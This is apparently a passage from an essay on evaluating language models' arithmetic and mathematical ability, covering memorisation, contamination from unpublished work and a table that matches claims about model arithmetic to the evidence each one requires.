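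Familiar methods may also come from unpublished work. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten other problems in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. If so, even a complete search of the literature would have missed the source.

These results also change what "reliably" has to mean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model behind the October results tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. If a model got 9% of its multiplications right, that would be little evidence that it could multiply, since some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses or well-known products. A long proof is almost impossible to guess, so even one correct proof is strong evidence of ability. Trying many candidates can sometimes produce a counterexample, but only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

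The proofs of 2026 refute the general claim that language models can only return answers they have stored. They don't show how GPT-J or a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gets from 23 × 18 to 414, because those are different and much weaker models. But long arithmetic problems have the same main advantage as unsolved conjectures, which is that a model can't have stored the answer. Nobody has ever written down the product of two random 20-digit numbers. A model could still reuse a known method, and that is what multiplication problems are meant to test.

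### The evidence that each claim needs

The table lists claims that people make about a model's arithmetic, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last claim has no upper limit, so no finite test can establish it, and a researcher who has tested up to 50 digits should state that limit.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The model did not recall this equation | No match in any stage of training, in any likely written form, or a counting argument that makes a match very improbable |
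| The model did recall this equation | A match, together with much worse results on an equally hard but rarer problem, or a stored error that the model repeats |
| The model did not copy the answer | The same answer after the researcher removes or changes the numbers it could have copied from the prompt or the working |
| Seeing these numbers in training helped | Higher accuracy on numbers that the researcher added to training at random than on those left out |
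| The model combines familiar numbers in new ways | High accuracy on pairs held out in both orders, with each number still present in other training problems |
| The model handles new numbers | High accuracy on numbers absent from all training, with a record of which digits it had seen in which places |
| The model uses a particular method, such as carrying | Changes to the internal activity that represents a carry, which alter the answer as the method predicts |
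| The model applies the operation to any numbers | High accuracy across lengths, layouts and digit patterns far outside training, errors no more common than occasional slips would produce, and an account of the mechanism that explains why it should keep working |
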